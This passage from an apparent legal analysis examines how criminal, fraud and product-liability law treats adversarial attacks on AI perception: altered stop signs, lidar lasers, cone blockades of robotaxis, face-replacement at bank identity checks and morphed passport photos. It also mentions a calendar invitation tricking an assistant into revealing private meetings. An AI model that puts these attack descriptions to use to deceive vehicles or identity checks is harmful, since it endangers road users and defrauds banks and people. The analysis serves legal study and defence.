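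This makes it harder to prosecute a sign attack under the parts of the Act that require access, because the attacker does not get past any access barrier. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court applied the same idea to public web pages and concluded that collecting data from them was probably not access without authorisation. By analogy, anyone may place an object in front of a camera on a public street.

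*Van Buren* did not decide what section 1030(a)(5)(A) means, because the sergeant had damaged nothing. But in its reasoning, the majority said the Act's definitions of damage and loss concern technological harm, such as corrupted files. A defence lawyer can quote that passage in a stop-sign case, where no file is corrupted. The court also worried that a broad reading would criminalise people who break minor rules at work. Calo and colleagues have a similar worry about sign attacks. If a defaced sign counts as a transmission that damages a computer, make-up that confuses an airport camera may count as one too.

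After *Van Buren*, the defence therefore has the better argument about a sticker, at least on damage. A prosecutor with a good state-law case would have little reason to risk a federal charge over a sticker. The federal case is stronger for lasers, jamming and injected frames, because *Mitra* still supports a charge and prosecutors can cite *Thomas* against the claim that an open sensor implies consent.

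### System interference under the Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that the US and the UK have joined, requires its members to criminalise acts including illegal access (Article 2) and system interference (Article 5). System interference means intentionally and seriously hindering the functioning of a computer system, without right, through acts such as inputting, transmitting, altering or suppressing computer data. Prosecutors must bring charges under the national law that implements the treaty, not under the treaty itself.

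Article 5 is difficult to apply to an altered stop sign. The treaty defines computer data as information in a form suitable for processing by a computer, and paint on metal is not in that form until the camera has turned it into pixels. The prosecution would therefore have to argue that whoever alters the sign is inputting data through the camera.

The other difficulty is the word "hindering". A car that stops for a phantom pedestrian has clearly been hindered, but one that misreads a sign and drives through a junction without stopping is still functioning, though wrongly and far more dangerously. A court that read the word narrowly could convict someone who halts a robotaxi as a prank but acquit someone who makes one crash. The treaty also lets each country decide how serious the hindrance must be, so the same act may be a crime in one member state but not in another.

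### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits the stop sign better than either of these. It applies to someone who does an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer", knows the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. Impairing a program or the reliability of data also counts, and the impairment can be temporary. A false "speed limit" entry in the car's record of its surroundings is a natural example of unreliable data. The prosecution does not have to show that any impairment happened. The maximum sentence is ten years.

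An act is unauthorised if the person responsible for the computer has not consented to it. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), decided under an earlier version of the section, a teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer. The court reasoned that the owner of an email system open to the public consents to ordinary emails but not to a flood sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a carmaker can be said to consent to its cameras capturing ordinary signs, posters and graffiti, but not a pattern computed to defeat them.

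The weak point is the phrase "in relation to a computer". The attacker may never have seen the car, and the sign is there whether or not a car with a camera passes. A court might find the link between the act and a computer too remote, particularly since other laws already protect signs. That link would be much easier to prove if the attacker aimed a laser at one car's lidar.

Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the economy, the environment or national security. Human welfare includes life, health and transport. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, or life imprisonment if the act caused or risked serious harm to life, health or national security. The section could apply to an attack that disabled a fleet of robotaxis and blocked a city's ambulances.

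Section 1, on unauthorised access, matters for language models because it requires only that the offender makes a computer perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data without permission. Sending a calendar invitation that makes an assistant reveal private meetings seems to meet this test, even though the attacker has no password and never logs in.

### Causing danger to road users: sections 22A and 22B

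Section 22A of the UK's Road Traffic Act 1988 requires no theory about computers. It applies in England and Wales to anyone who intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, does one of three things:

- causes anything to be on or over a road
- interferes with a motor vehicle, trailer or cycle
- interferes, directly or indirectly, with traffic equipment, which includes road signs.

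It must also be obvious to a reasonable person that the act would be dangerous, meaning it could injure someone or seriously damage property. The maximum sentence is seven years.

Putting a sticker on a stop sign is interference with traffic equipment. The danger is harder to prove, because a human driver can still read the sign and an ordinary passer-by would see only graffiti. But under the section, the court must take account of anything the accused is shown to have known. Someone who computed the pattern to fool cars knew why it was dangerous, and a jury must judge the danger with that knowledge in mind. A teenager who put a band's sticker in the same place would probably not be guilty, even if a car misread the sign.

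The law applies less clearly to sensor attacks. Aiming a laser at a moving car's lidar could count as interfering with a motor vehicle. Projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto the road raises the odder question of whether an image made of light is a "thing" on the road.

Parliament has added an aggravated offence for automated vehicles. Section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) inserts a new section 22B into the Road Traffic Act, with a maximum of 14 years. The prosecution has to prove that:

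1. the defendant committed an offence under section 22A
2. that conduct caused an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction
3. the infraction caused the death of another person, or serious injury to them.

The section was not in force in spring 2026, and the government had said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until a commencement order brings the section into force, section 22A remains available, and English prosecutors can charge manslaughter if someone dies. In *R v Meeking* (2012), the Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter conviction of a passenger who had pulled a car's handbrake at speed, killing the driver. The unlawful act was an offence under section 22A.

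Even when it is in force, section 22B will not cover every serious attack. An authorised vehicle is one that the government has approved to drive itself, so a car that its driver must supervise throughout does not count. A traffic infraction is, broadly, something that would have been an offence or led to a penalty if a person had been driving, such as running a stop sign. If a phantom obstacle made a vehicle brake as a careful driver would, and the car behind ran into it, the braking might not be an infraction. The attacker could then avoid liability under section 22B however badly someone was hurt. Neither 22A nor 22B applies in Scotland, where prosecutors can use the common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct.

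The same Act makes it an offence for the person in the vehicle, the "user-in-charge", to switch on self-driving when it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the vehicle is in a dangerous state. This could apply to someone who sees that a stranger has stuck film over the cameras and switches on self-driving anyway. If a death results, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

The table sets out how well each of the main offences fits someone who puts a computed sticker on a stop sign:

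| Offence | What the person must do | Harm required | State of mind | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Cause a transmission | Damage to a protected computer | Knows of the transmission and intends the damage | Doubtful |
| Budapest Convention, Article 5 | Input or alter computer data, or similar | Serious hindering of a system | Intent | Doubtful if the car keeps moving |
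| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | None | Knows the act is unauthorised; intends impairment or is reckless about it | Good, if a sign is close enough to the computer |
| Road Traffic Act, section 22A | Interfere with traffic equipment | None, but the danger must be obvious | Intends the interference | Strong |

### Proving intent

The CFAA has the strictest intent requirement, because the defendant must intend the damage. An artist who pastes a bright poster beside a junction without intending any car to misread it does not meet that requirement. Recklessness is enough under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, so the same artist could be at risk in Britain if they had read that such posters confuse cars, put one up anyway, and knew the act was unauthorised.

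A computed pattern is useful evidence of intent, since nobody produces one by accident. Investigators might also find the surrogate model on the suspect's laptop, or earlier versions of the pattern with notes on how well each one worked. A written sign telling vehicles to proceed through a crossing can be even clearer evidence, because it has no obvious innocent purpose. A traffic cone is more ambiguous, because people move cones for many reasons.

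### Proving that the attack caused the crash

Finding an altered sign at the junction where a car crashed is not enough to prove that the sign caused the crash. The pattern must have fooled the detector, the error must have persisted through the tracker and planner, and the car must have hit someone because it failed to stop. A defence lawyer could point to the 2023 braking simulations, where printed signs that often fooled the detector never made the car cross the line, and suggest that something else caused the crash.

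Statistics alone may leave doubt about whether the sticker caused a failure. Suppose a car runs this stop sign once in 10,000 passes without the sticker and ten times in 10,000 with it. One failure in ten would have happened anyway, so the chance that the sticker caused any particular failure is 90%. That would be more than enough in a civil claim, where the claimant only needs to show that causation is more likely than not, but it is weak support for a criminal conviction. If the sticker raised the rate to one pass in five, the chance would be 99.95%.

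The car's own records can provide better evidence. An investigator can replay the recorded drive through the same software three times, once with the sign as it was, once with a clean sign and once with a plain sticker of the same size. If the car stops only in the second and third replays, the computed pattern caused the failure to stop. The operator therefore needs to keep the sensor data and the exact software version, which an update could overwrite.

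In English law, an attacker's act need not be the only cause of a death, as long as it contributed significantly. The attacker is not usually excused by someone else's carelessness, such as a safety driver looking at a phone or a maker leaving a known weakness unfixed. Section 22B requires the prosecution to prove both that the interference caused the infraction and that the infraction caused the injury.

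A Florida case shows how hard it can be to prove even a simple chain of causation. In 1997 a jury convicted three young people of manslaughter after three teenagers died at a junction where the stop sign was down. The defendants had stolen other signs but denied touching that one, and an appeals court overturned the convictions in 2001. If the sign had instead been altered with a sticker, prosecutors would still have to prove who tampered with it, and would also have to explain what the car's software did.

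### When an attack fails

Nearly all the hiding attacks on production cars failed, so most attackers who copy a published sticker will probably fail too. The law on attempts therefore matters more in practice than the law on successful attacks.

The CFAA punishes attempts as well as completed offences. For an attempt, American courts generally require intent and a substantial step towards the crime, and it is usually no defence that the method could not have worked. Calo and colleagues ask whether someone who defaces a sign attempts to attack every car that passes, including those driven by humans. If 200 robotaxis pass each day for a week, the prosecution might count one attempt or 1,400. Counting one attempt for each act of defacement seems more sensible, since the attacker acted only once. The court could still consider the number of passing cars when deciding the sentence.

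The two British offences are simpler to apply. Someone can be guilty under section 22A before any car arrives, because the offence consists of interfering with the sign in obviously dangerous circumstances. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act also requires no result. If the sticker created no danger because it could not have fooled any car, the prosecution could still charge an attempt under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, which applies even when the full offence was impossible to commit.

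### Cone blockades in San Francisco and Denver

People have interfered with robotaxis far more often by stopping them than by making them crash, and the ordinary offences work least well against stopping them. In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel, which opposed the expansion of Waymo and Cruise, showed on TikTok that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of either company's cars disabled the car (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Waymo was then running about 100 cars in San Francisco at a time, so ten people with cones could have stopped a tenth of them.

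In the autumn of 2026, according to the police report, a man in Denver stopped his car in front of Waymo vehicles in and around the city centre and placed orange traffic cones around each one so that it could not move. He then threw eggs at it and drove away. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the cars' software treats cones as marking an area they must not enter.

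Waymo counted at least 30 such attacks after it launched its service in the city that September, and attributed them all to the same man. Its investigator reported seven of them to the police, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The police had photographs and video of him from the cars' cameras, and traced the Corolla to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor. They had not publicly identified him, and his motive is unknown.

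Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the Denver District Attorney, said, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," although some headlines attributed this doubt to the police. Jablow also told the news site Denverite that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to stop the behaviour. San Vicente (2026) reported in *Un mystérieux conducteur de Lyft harcèle les robotaxis Waymo* that prosecutors regarded the attacks as a civil matter.

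Waymo disagreed that there was no damage. It had taken the cars out of service and paid for cleaning. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* puts the cost at up to $2,000, while Tangermann gives about $2,000 as the total for all the incidents. *Un homme s'est lancé à la poursuite des Waymo à Denver* reports that the company asked for the man to be prosecuted, but its spokesman said only that Waymo would support whatever steps officers thought appropriate. On 3 December 2026, Stumpf reported that officials were still investigating whether the conduct was a crime worth prosecuting.

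Jablow's reasoning fits a charge of damaging property, but Colorado also has offences that do not require damage, including obstructing a street and throwing objects at vehicles. Prosecutors may have thought these too minor to pursue, or hard to prove against someone they could not name. An English court might have treated the egging as criminal damage. In *Hardman* (1986), protesters who drew on a pavement in water-soluble paint were guilty of that offence because the council had to pay to clean it off.

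The CFAA defines damage more broadly than property law does and includes loss of availability, which arguably covers a car that cannot move. A federal prosecutor, though not a district attorney, could try to bring a charge under it. The $2,000 cleaning bill is below the $5,000 threshold, but lost fares might also count, and an average loss of $167 from each of 30 incidents would be enough. If the man trapped at least ten different cars within a year, the prosecutor would not need to meet the money threshold. It would be harder to show that placing a cone is a transmission. The Corolla weakens that argument too, because a car parked across the lane would also have stopped a human driver, without deceiving any software.

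## When deceiving or avoiding face recognition is a crime

Passing as someone else or obtaining a document with a false photograph is usually a crime when the aim is money or a passport. Avoiding recognition is usually lawful, except at some protests or when it helps someone commit another crime.

### Lying to a machine

English law used to define most fraud as obtaining something by deception, and judges doubted that anyone could deceive a machine. The principle drawn from *Davies v Flackett* (1973) is that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind. A thief who tricked a cash machine was still guilty of theft, which requires no deception. But the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to English law, warned in *Fraud* (2002) that obtaining services by giving false information to a computer might not be an offence.

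Parliament responded by removing deception from the definition. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, the offence is to make a false representation dishonestly, intending to make a gain or expose someone to loss. Section 2(5) applies the offence to anything submitted "in any form" to a system designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, with or without human involvement. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give the example of typing a number into a chip-and-PIN machine.

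A bank's face check is clearly such a system, because applicants send it video and it responds with a decision. A street camera fits the wording less well, because people who walk past it don't submit anything.

Germany kept its ordinary fraud offence for cases where a person is deceived and added a separate offence for computer fraud. Section 263a of its criminal code, translated on the legal reference site Lewik, covers people who cause a financial loss by influencing the result of data processing, for instance with incorrect data. American prosecutors mostly charge wire fraud, which is a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically across state lines. They do not have to prove that anyone believed the statements.

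### One false bank account under three laws

Suppose a man called Keller buys a scan of Moran's driving licence. During a bank's automated identity check, he uses live face replacement so that the video shows Moran's face. He opens an account in Moran's name and withdraws a £3,000 overdraft. In England, the case against him under section 2 would be:

| Element | Keller's conduct |
|---|---|
| A representation | By submitting the video and licence, he implies that he is Moran |
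| Made to a person or a suitable system | The bank's check receives and responds to communications |
| Untrue or misleading, as he knows | He knows that he is not Moran |
| Dishonest | Ordinary decent people would call this dishonest |
| Intended to bring a gain or expose someone to loss | He wants the overdraft |

The test of dishonesty comes from *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). A jury decides what the defendant knew and believed, then judges his conduct by the standards of ordinary people. It does not matter whether he thought himself honest, although the explanatory notes still describe an older test under which it did.

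Keller commits the offence when he submits the video, even if the bank rejects it. A failed attack on a face matcher can therefore be a completed fraud, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Possessing a program for use in fraud is also an offence, so police who found the face-replacement software on his laptop might be able to act before he used it.

A German prosecutor would have to prove that Keller sought an unlawful financial benefit, influenced the result of data processing in one of the listed ways, and thereby caused a loss. The false video and the unauthorised use of Moran's details should count as influencing the result. The loss is clearest once Keller withdraws the overdraft, and until then the prosecutor could charge an attempt. The maximum sentence is normally five years. If a bank employee had watched the video and approved the account, ordinary fraud would apply instead. German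 investigators therefore need to know whether a person or a program made the decision, though this hardly matters in England.

In the United States, Keller could be charged with wire fraud because he used a false identity, intended to defraud and the transmission crossed state lines. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution. Aggravated identity theft adds a mandatory two years for knowingly using another person's "means of identification" during certain crimes, including wire fraud. Federal law defines that phrase to include unique biometric data, so Moran's face may count as well as his name. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited the charge to cases where the misuse of identity is central to the crime, as it is here.

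The identity theft charge would fail if Keller had invented the name and generated the face, because *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) requires proof that the defendant knew the identity belonged to a real person. It would also fail if he had used his own name and worn a disguise to open a second account and collect the new customer's bonus again. Both would still be fraud, because he would be lying to the bank for money.

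### The wig case

Eric Jaklitsch, a benefit fraudster mentioned in NIST's taxonomy, filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California with stolen identities. Prosecutors said he wore a large, curly orange wig to get fake driving licences past the identity company ID.me, The Daily Beast reported. One of the licences did not even list a city, according to the blog Frank on Fraud.

He received six years and nine months in prison for this and a separate loan fraud. *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, puts the loss from the unemployment claims at $3.4 million or more. The charges in that case were wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The announcement mentions false information sent to ID.me but neither the wig nor face recognition. Those charges applied whether the software had mistaken him for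 someone else or had correctly matched his face, in the wig, to a fake licence showing him in the same wig.

The Spanish case over electronic signature certificates involved more advanced face replacement, but SC Media reported only an arrest, so the case does not show how a court would treat the technique.

### Why a bank may win the criminal case and lose the civil one

A bank that sues a fraudster for deceit must prove that it relied on the lie, which the Fraud Act does not require. In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), the Danish tax authority sued in the Commercial Court to recover about £1.4 billion that it had paid on more than 4,000 invalid refund claims. It lost because its controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". The judge found that people had exploited the authority but had not misled it in the way it alleged. Danish courts had already convicted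 several of the defendants.

The ruling leaves open the possibility that a computer can be deceived in civil law. In an earlier case, described in Out-Law's *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, a judge accepted that lying to Renault's ordering system could be deceit, although Renault lost for another reason. The law firm Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) explains that a claimant can show "systemic reliance" if it designed its system to depend on a statement being true. The Danish authority had produced no evidence of such a design. The Court of Appeal is due to hear its appeal in March 2027.

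A bank with a working face check should be able to show systemic reliance, since the check exists to refuse anyone who is not the person on the document. This would be harder to show if the bank's system accepted every application that staff had no time to review. Keller could then argue that the account would have opened whatever the video showed, but he would still be guilty of fraud.

### Passports with blended photographs

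A morphed passport is hard to prosecute as a forgery because the government itself issued it. Under the UK's Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, a document is false only if it misstates matters such as who made it, when, or in what circumstances. The 2018 German passport with a blended photograph would probably not have counted as false under that definition.

It is more doubtful that the photograph itself is a false document. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 2000)*, the Court of Appeal held that an automatic record of a lorry's journey was a false document because it showed a second driver who did not exist. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a passport photograph purports to come from a camera pointed at one person, and is false if it did not. The argument would still apply at an automated passport office or border gate, because the 1981 Act treats making a machine respond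 to a false document like persuading a person to accept it. Germany has a similar rule in *§ 270 StGB* (Lexmea), which treats falsely influencing data processing as equivalent to deception in legal dealings.

A charge based on the application is simpler. Section 36 of the Criminal Justice Act 1925 makes it an offence to obtain a passport with a statement the applicant knows is untrue, with a maximum sentence of two years. Under the Identity Documents Act 2010, the maximum is ten years for holding a genuine passport that was obtained with false information, if the holder intends to use it as proof of identity or let another person do so.

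Both offences depend on identifying something false in the application, but a morph does resemble the applicant. If the applicant has only confirmed that the picture is a good likeness, the defence can say that this was true. A blend with 70% of the applicant's features might look more like them than an unaltered photograph from nine years ago. The prosecution's case is much stronger if the applicant has declared that the photograph is genuine and unaltered. The US passport form includes a declaration that the photograph is genuine and current, and a knowingly false statement on the form can be punished by up to ten years in prison. Passport authorities elsewhere could mostly remove this defence by adding one question that explicitly asks whether the photograph has been edited or blended.

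An applicant may still claim to have used a beauty filter without realising that it mattered. Software that reconstructs the second face could help rebut that claim, particularly if the face belongs to someone who later travelled on the passport.

That traveller is easier to convict than the applicant. The passport is in someone else's name, and the 2010 Act separately covers possessing another person's identity document in order to pass as that person. The prosecution does not have to prove how the photograph was made. It can then charge the applicant with helping or conspiring with the traveller.

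The Fraud Act is less useful at a border, because the gain or loss it requires must be in money or other property, and entering a country is neither. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Fraud Act 2006*, tells prosecutors to choose the charge that describes what happened, and lists forgery and computer misuse among the alternatives.

### Hiding from a camera

English law does not generally require people in the street to show their faces to a camera. During its early trials of live face recognition, London's Metropolitan Police told the public that avoiding the cameras was not an offence. Avoidance could still attract attention. In Romford in 2019, officers stopped a man who had covered his face as he passed the cameras. He objected angrily, and they fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour rather than for hiding his face.

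France has banned most face coverings in public since 2011, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2014. The owner of a shop or stadium can require people to uncover their faces to enter, but breaking a private rule is not in itself a crime.

Concealment matters more when it helps someone commit another offence. Under English law, a person who carries patterned glasses to wear while shoplifting can be guilty of going equipped to steal. Sentencing guidelines for robbery treat an attempt to conceal identity as a reason for a longer sentence. In both cases, the prosecutor does not have to show that the disguise worked on any camera.

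### The protest-disguise offence in England and Wales

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created a broader offence, in force since 29 June 2026. In public places within an area that police have designated, section 157 makes it an offence to wear or use an item that conceals one's own or another person's identity. The maximum penalty is one month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both.

An officer of at least the rank of inspector can designate an area for up to 24 hours. The officer must reasonably believe that a protest is or may be taking place there, that it has involved or is likely to involve offences, and that the designation is expedient to prevent or limit them. A superintendent can extend the designation by another 24 hours. Police must take all reasonable steps to notify the public, and nobody commits the offence if the police fail to do so.

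The prosecution does not have to prove that the accused joined the protest, planned a crime or meant to hide, so a bystander in a scarf could be guilty. The accused has a defence if they prove that they wore the item for health, religious observance or work. The Act has no defence for privacy, even for a refugee who fears that a foreign government will identify them from photographs.

Section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 already allowed police to order people to remove disguises in certain areas. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a loophole in that power lets people take off a mask when ordered and put it back on elsewhere. The College of Policing's *Face coverings and pyrotechnics at protests* describes an earlier proposal, narrower than the new law, that would have made it an offence to ignore an order to remove a covering.

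The policing argument for banning masks is that someone who throws a bottle from a masked crowd may never be identified, and officers cannot follow everyone they have told to unmask. A ban that applies before any violence starts also preserves evidence that a later arrest cannot recover. The factsheet gives no figures for how often masks have prevented a conviction.

Civil liberties groups reply that the offence mainly affects peaceful people. Liberty's *Protest rights* argues that many people can protest safely only with their faces covered. Face recognition strengthens this argument, because anyone who obtains a photograph of a crowd can search it years later with a better model. While the law was still a bill, *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025) identified possible conflicts with the rights to free expression and assembly. Courts may have to decide whether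 particular designations are proportionate.

In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a critic objected that the expected offences could be minor and that the power could be circular, since an officer might designate an area because people were likely to commit the offence of concealing their identity there. This objection seems strongest for the second 24 hours, because a superintendent can then take into account offences already committed in connection with the protest, which could include wearing masks in the designated area.

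Parliament could have reduced these problems by requiring proof that the accused meant to avoid being identified for a crime. That would protect the refugee and the bystander, but it would also make the offence much less useful to police, who often cannot tell in time what a masked person intends.

The Act also leaves unclear whether it covers face paint and patterned glasses. Glasses are plainly an item, and a court might treat paint as one too. A full mask hides the face from both people and software, but friends and police officers may easily recognise someone in paint or patterned glasses even when a face matcher fails. If "conceals" included concealment from software, guilt could depend on which model the police used and what match threshold they had set, which a protester could not know. A court should therefore be reluctant to read the word that way.

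### Mask laws in American states

Several American states passed laws against wearing masks in the mid-20th century to restrain the Ku Klux Klan, and some have recently passed new ones. In 2024 North Carolina increased the penalty for crimes committed by people who wear masks to hide their identity. It kept an exemption for masks worn to prevent the spread of disease, but required wearers to remove them temporarily in some situations, such as when a police officer asks during a traffic stop. That year, Nassau County, New York, banned wearing masks in public to hide one's identity, with exemptions for health and religion.

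In 2025, New York State adopted a narrower rule that makes it an additional offence to hide one's face while committing or fleeing from certain crimes. Peaceful protesters in masks and shoppers who wear face paint to avoid cameras do not break this law. The law is weak because police still have to identify masked offenders before anyone can charge them.

### Whether a stop-sign theory would reach make-up

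Calo and colleagues warn that if the CFAA is read broadly enough to cover defacing a stop sign, it might also cover wearing make-up to confuse an airport camera. They also describe a shoplifter whose make-up makes her look like another person to the store's cameras but not to its staff.

The comparison holds for most of the offence. The sign and the face both reach the camera as reflected light, so a court could not easily call only one of them a transmission. In both cases, the person intends the system to make a mistake. A sign misread as a speed limit leaves a false entry in the car's records, much as an impersonation does in the store's, while an undetected sign leaves no entry, much as when a person avoids recognition.

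Calo and colleagues point out that people have a right to paint their own faces but not to deface road signs. This difference separates the two cases better than physical danger does, since an altered sign may hurt nobody and a disguise may help a criminal. However, the relevant part of the CFAA concerns permission to damage the computer, which the camera's owner has not given either. The right to wear make-up would therefore help the defence only if a court considered it when deciding what counts as damage or a transmission.

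The risk of criminalising a commuter who paints their face to avoid cameras is a good reason to reject the broad reading of the CFAA, and the Supreme Court's emphasis on technological harm in *Van Buren* makes it easier for a court to do so. But that risk is a weak objection to using other laws to punish people who alter stop signs. The UK's road traffic offence requires obvious danger, and its fraud offence requires an intended gain or loss, so neither applies to the commuter. The Computer Misuse Act poses a greater risk to them because it covers unauthorised acts that make data unreliable. The commuter's best defence under that Act is that a camera's owner has no authority over what people wear in a public street.

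German law has a more useful distinction, between interfering with a recording and changing what is recorded. Its offence of forging technical records, also translated by Lewik, includes influencing a record by "interfering with the recording process". A coil that puts false lines into a camera's image does this, whereas make-up changes only the face, which the camera still records accurately. A sticker on a stop sign would fall outside the offence for the same reason, leaving it to the laws that protect road users.

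## Legal duties of makers and operators, and legal risks for security testers

Police may never find the person who altered a sign or injected a video, or that person may have no money to compensate victims. Victims therefore often claim against the company that made or ran the system. Lawmakers have begun to require these companies to prepare for attacks, but outside testers who look for weaknesses still risk prosecution or a lawsuit.

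### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop and sell these systems, must make them resilient to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their outputs. The European Commission's *Article 15* names adversarial examples and data poisoning among these attacks, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". The maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

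Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard on quality management and no others.

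Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found that these provisions have shortcomings and that their terms do not match those of machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental changes and deliberate attacks, whereas Article 15 covers faults and errors under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. A supplier who claims robustness in the legal sense may therefore have tested only for accidental changes, such as fog or worn signs, and not for attacks.

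These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The dates now depend on the type of system:

| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Face search in a crowd | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in traffic control or power supply | From 2 December 2027 |
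| AI safety component in a lift | From 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial robot with an AI safety component | Not directly; similar rules are due under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Car or drone | Not directly; the Commission must take its requirements into account in certain new vehicle and aviation rules |
| One-to-one face check at a bank | Usually not at all |

The bank's check is not covered because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. For cars, the European Commission's *Article 109* amends the EU's vehicle safety regulation to add a duty to take the requirements into account. The Commission can therefore adopt weaker rules for cars than those in Article 15.

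Systems already on sale get a further exemption. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a face search system before December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting Article 15, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private buyer should therefore ask when the supplier first sold the model and, if the exemption applies, write the resilience requirements into the contract.

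### Rules for vehicles and identity checks

Carmakers in the EU already have cybersecurity duties under UN Regulation 155, which has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A maker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management and a separate approval for each vehicle type. It has to assess the risks, test its protections, monitor attacks on cars in use and report to the approval authority at least once a year. It must also be able to analyse attempted attacks afterwards, which helps investigators replay a crash.

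An annex to the regulation lists threats that makers must consider. One is manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor. The annex does not mention altered signs, but a sticker on a sign manipulates what a camera collects in much the same way, so a maker would find it hard to justify leaving stickers out of its risk assessment. A maker can get approval without publishing any attack success rate. The regulation does not bind the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles and no federal safety standard covers cybersecurity.

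In 2025, NIST published new digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, for US federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. A bank can adopt the guidelines voluntarily. They call for a false match rate of no more than one in 10,000 and for tests against presentation attacks. For remote checks, they also call for analysing images for signs of forgery and for controls, such as detecting virtual cameras, that raise confidence that the images come from a real camera.

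A bank also needs the camera controls, because image analysis alone can miss an injected recording of a real person. The guidelines set no maximum success rate for injection attacks, so a buyer should ask for test results as well as a statement that the product follows the guidelines.

### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and victims will rely on the national laws that implement it. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Software now counts as a product, so the company that supplied a car's detector can be liable alongside the carmaker.

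The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements.

The main dispute will probably be whether a car is defective if a sticker on a sign can fool it. The victim can argue that people are entitled to expect a car to stop at a sign that any human driver can read. The maker can reply that nobody knows how to build a detector that resists every pattern. The victim's argument is stronger if a known design, such as a stored map of stop signs, would have prevented the crash. It is weaker if the victim can show only that a better product existed, because under the directive that alone does not prove a defect.

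Victims rarely have the evidence for such an argument, so the directive lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as sensor logs and test results, once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can rebut each presumption.

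An attacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability. The recitals in the Council of the EU's version give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the maker itself knew. Researchers published the stickered stop sign attack in 2017, so this defence would apply only to a new kind of attack.

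The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. If a fraudster fools a face check and steals a customer's savings, the directive probably does not cover the loss, because stolen money is not damaged property. A robotaxi company cannot claim for its wrecked cars either, because they are business property.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

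### Immunity and disclosure in the UK

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat of an approved car is a "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on and they are not controlling the car. A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, but can still be guilty of being drunk or unlicensed, because those offences concern their own condition or qualifications.

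The immunity usually ends if the car asks the person to take over and they have not done so in the time allowed. An attacker who blinds a sensor could therefore trigger such a request and expose an inattentive user to prosecution. The immunity also does not protect someone who deliberately interferes with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to. The accused has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no takeover period had expired, and most of the evidence for this will be in the maker's logs.

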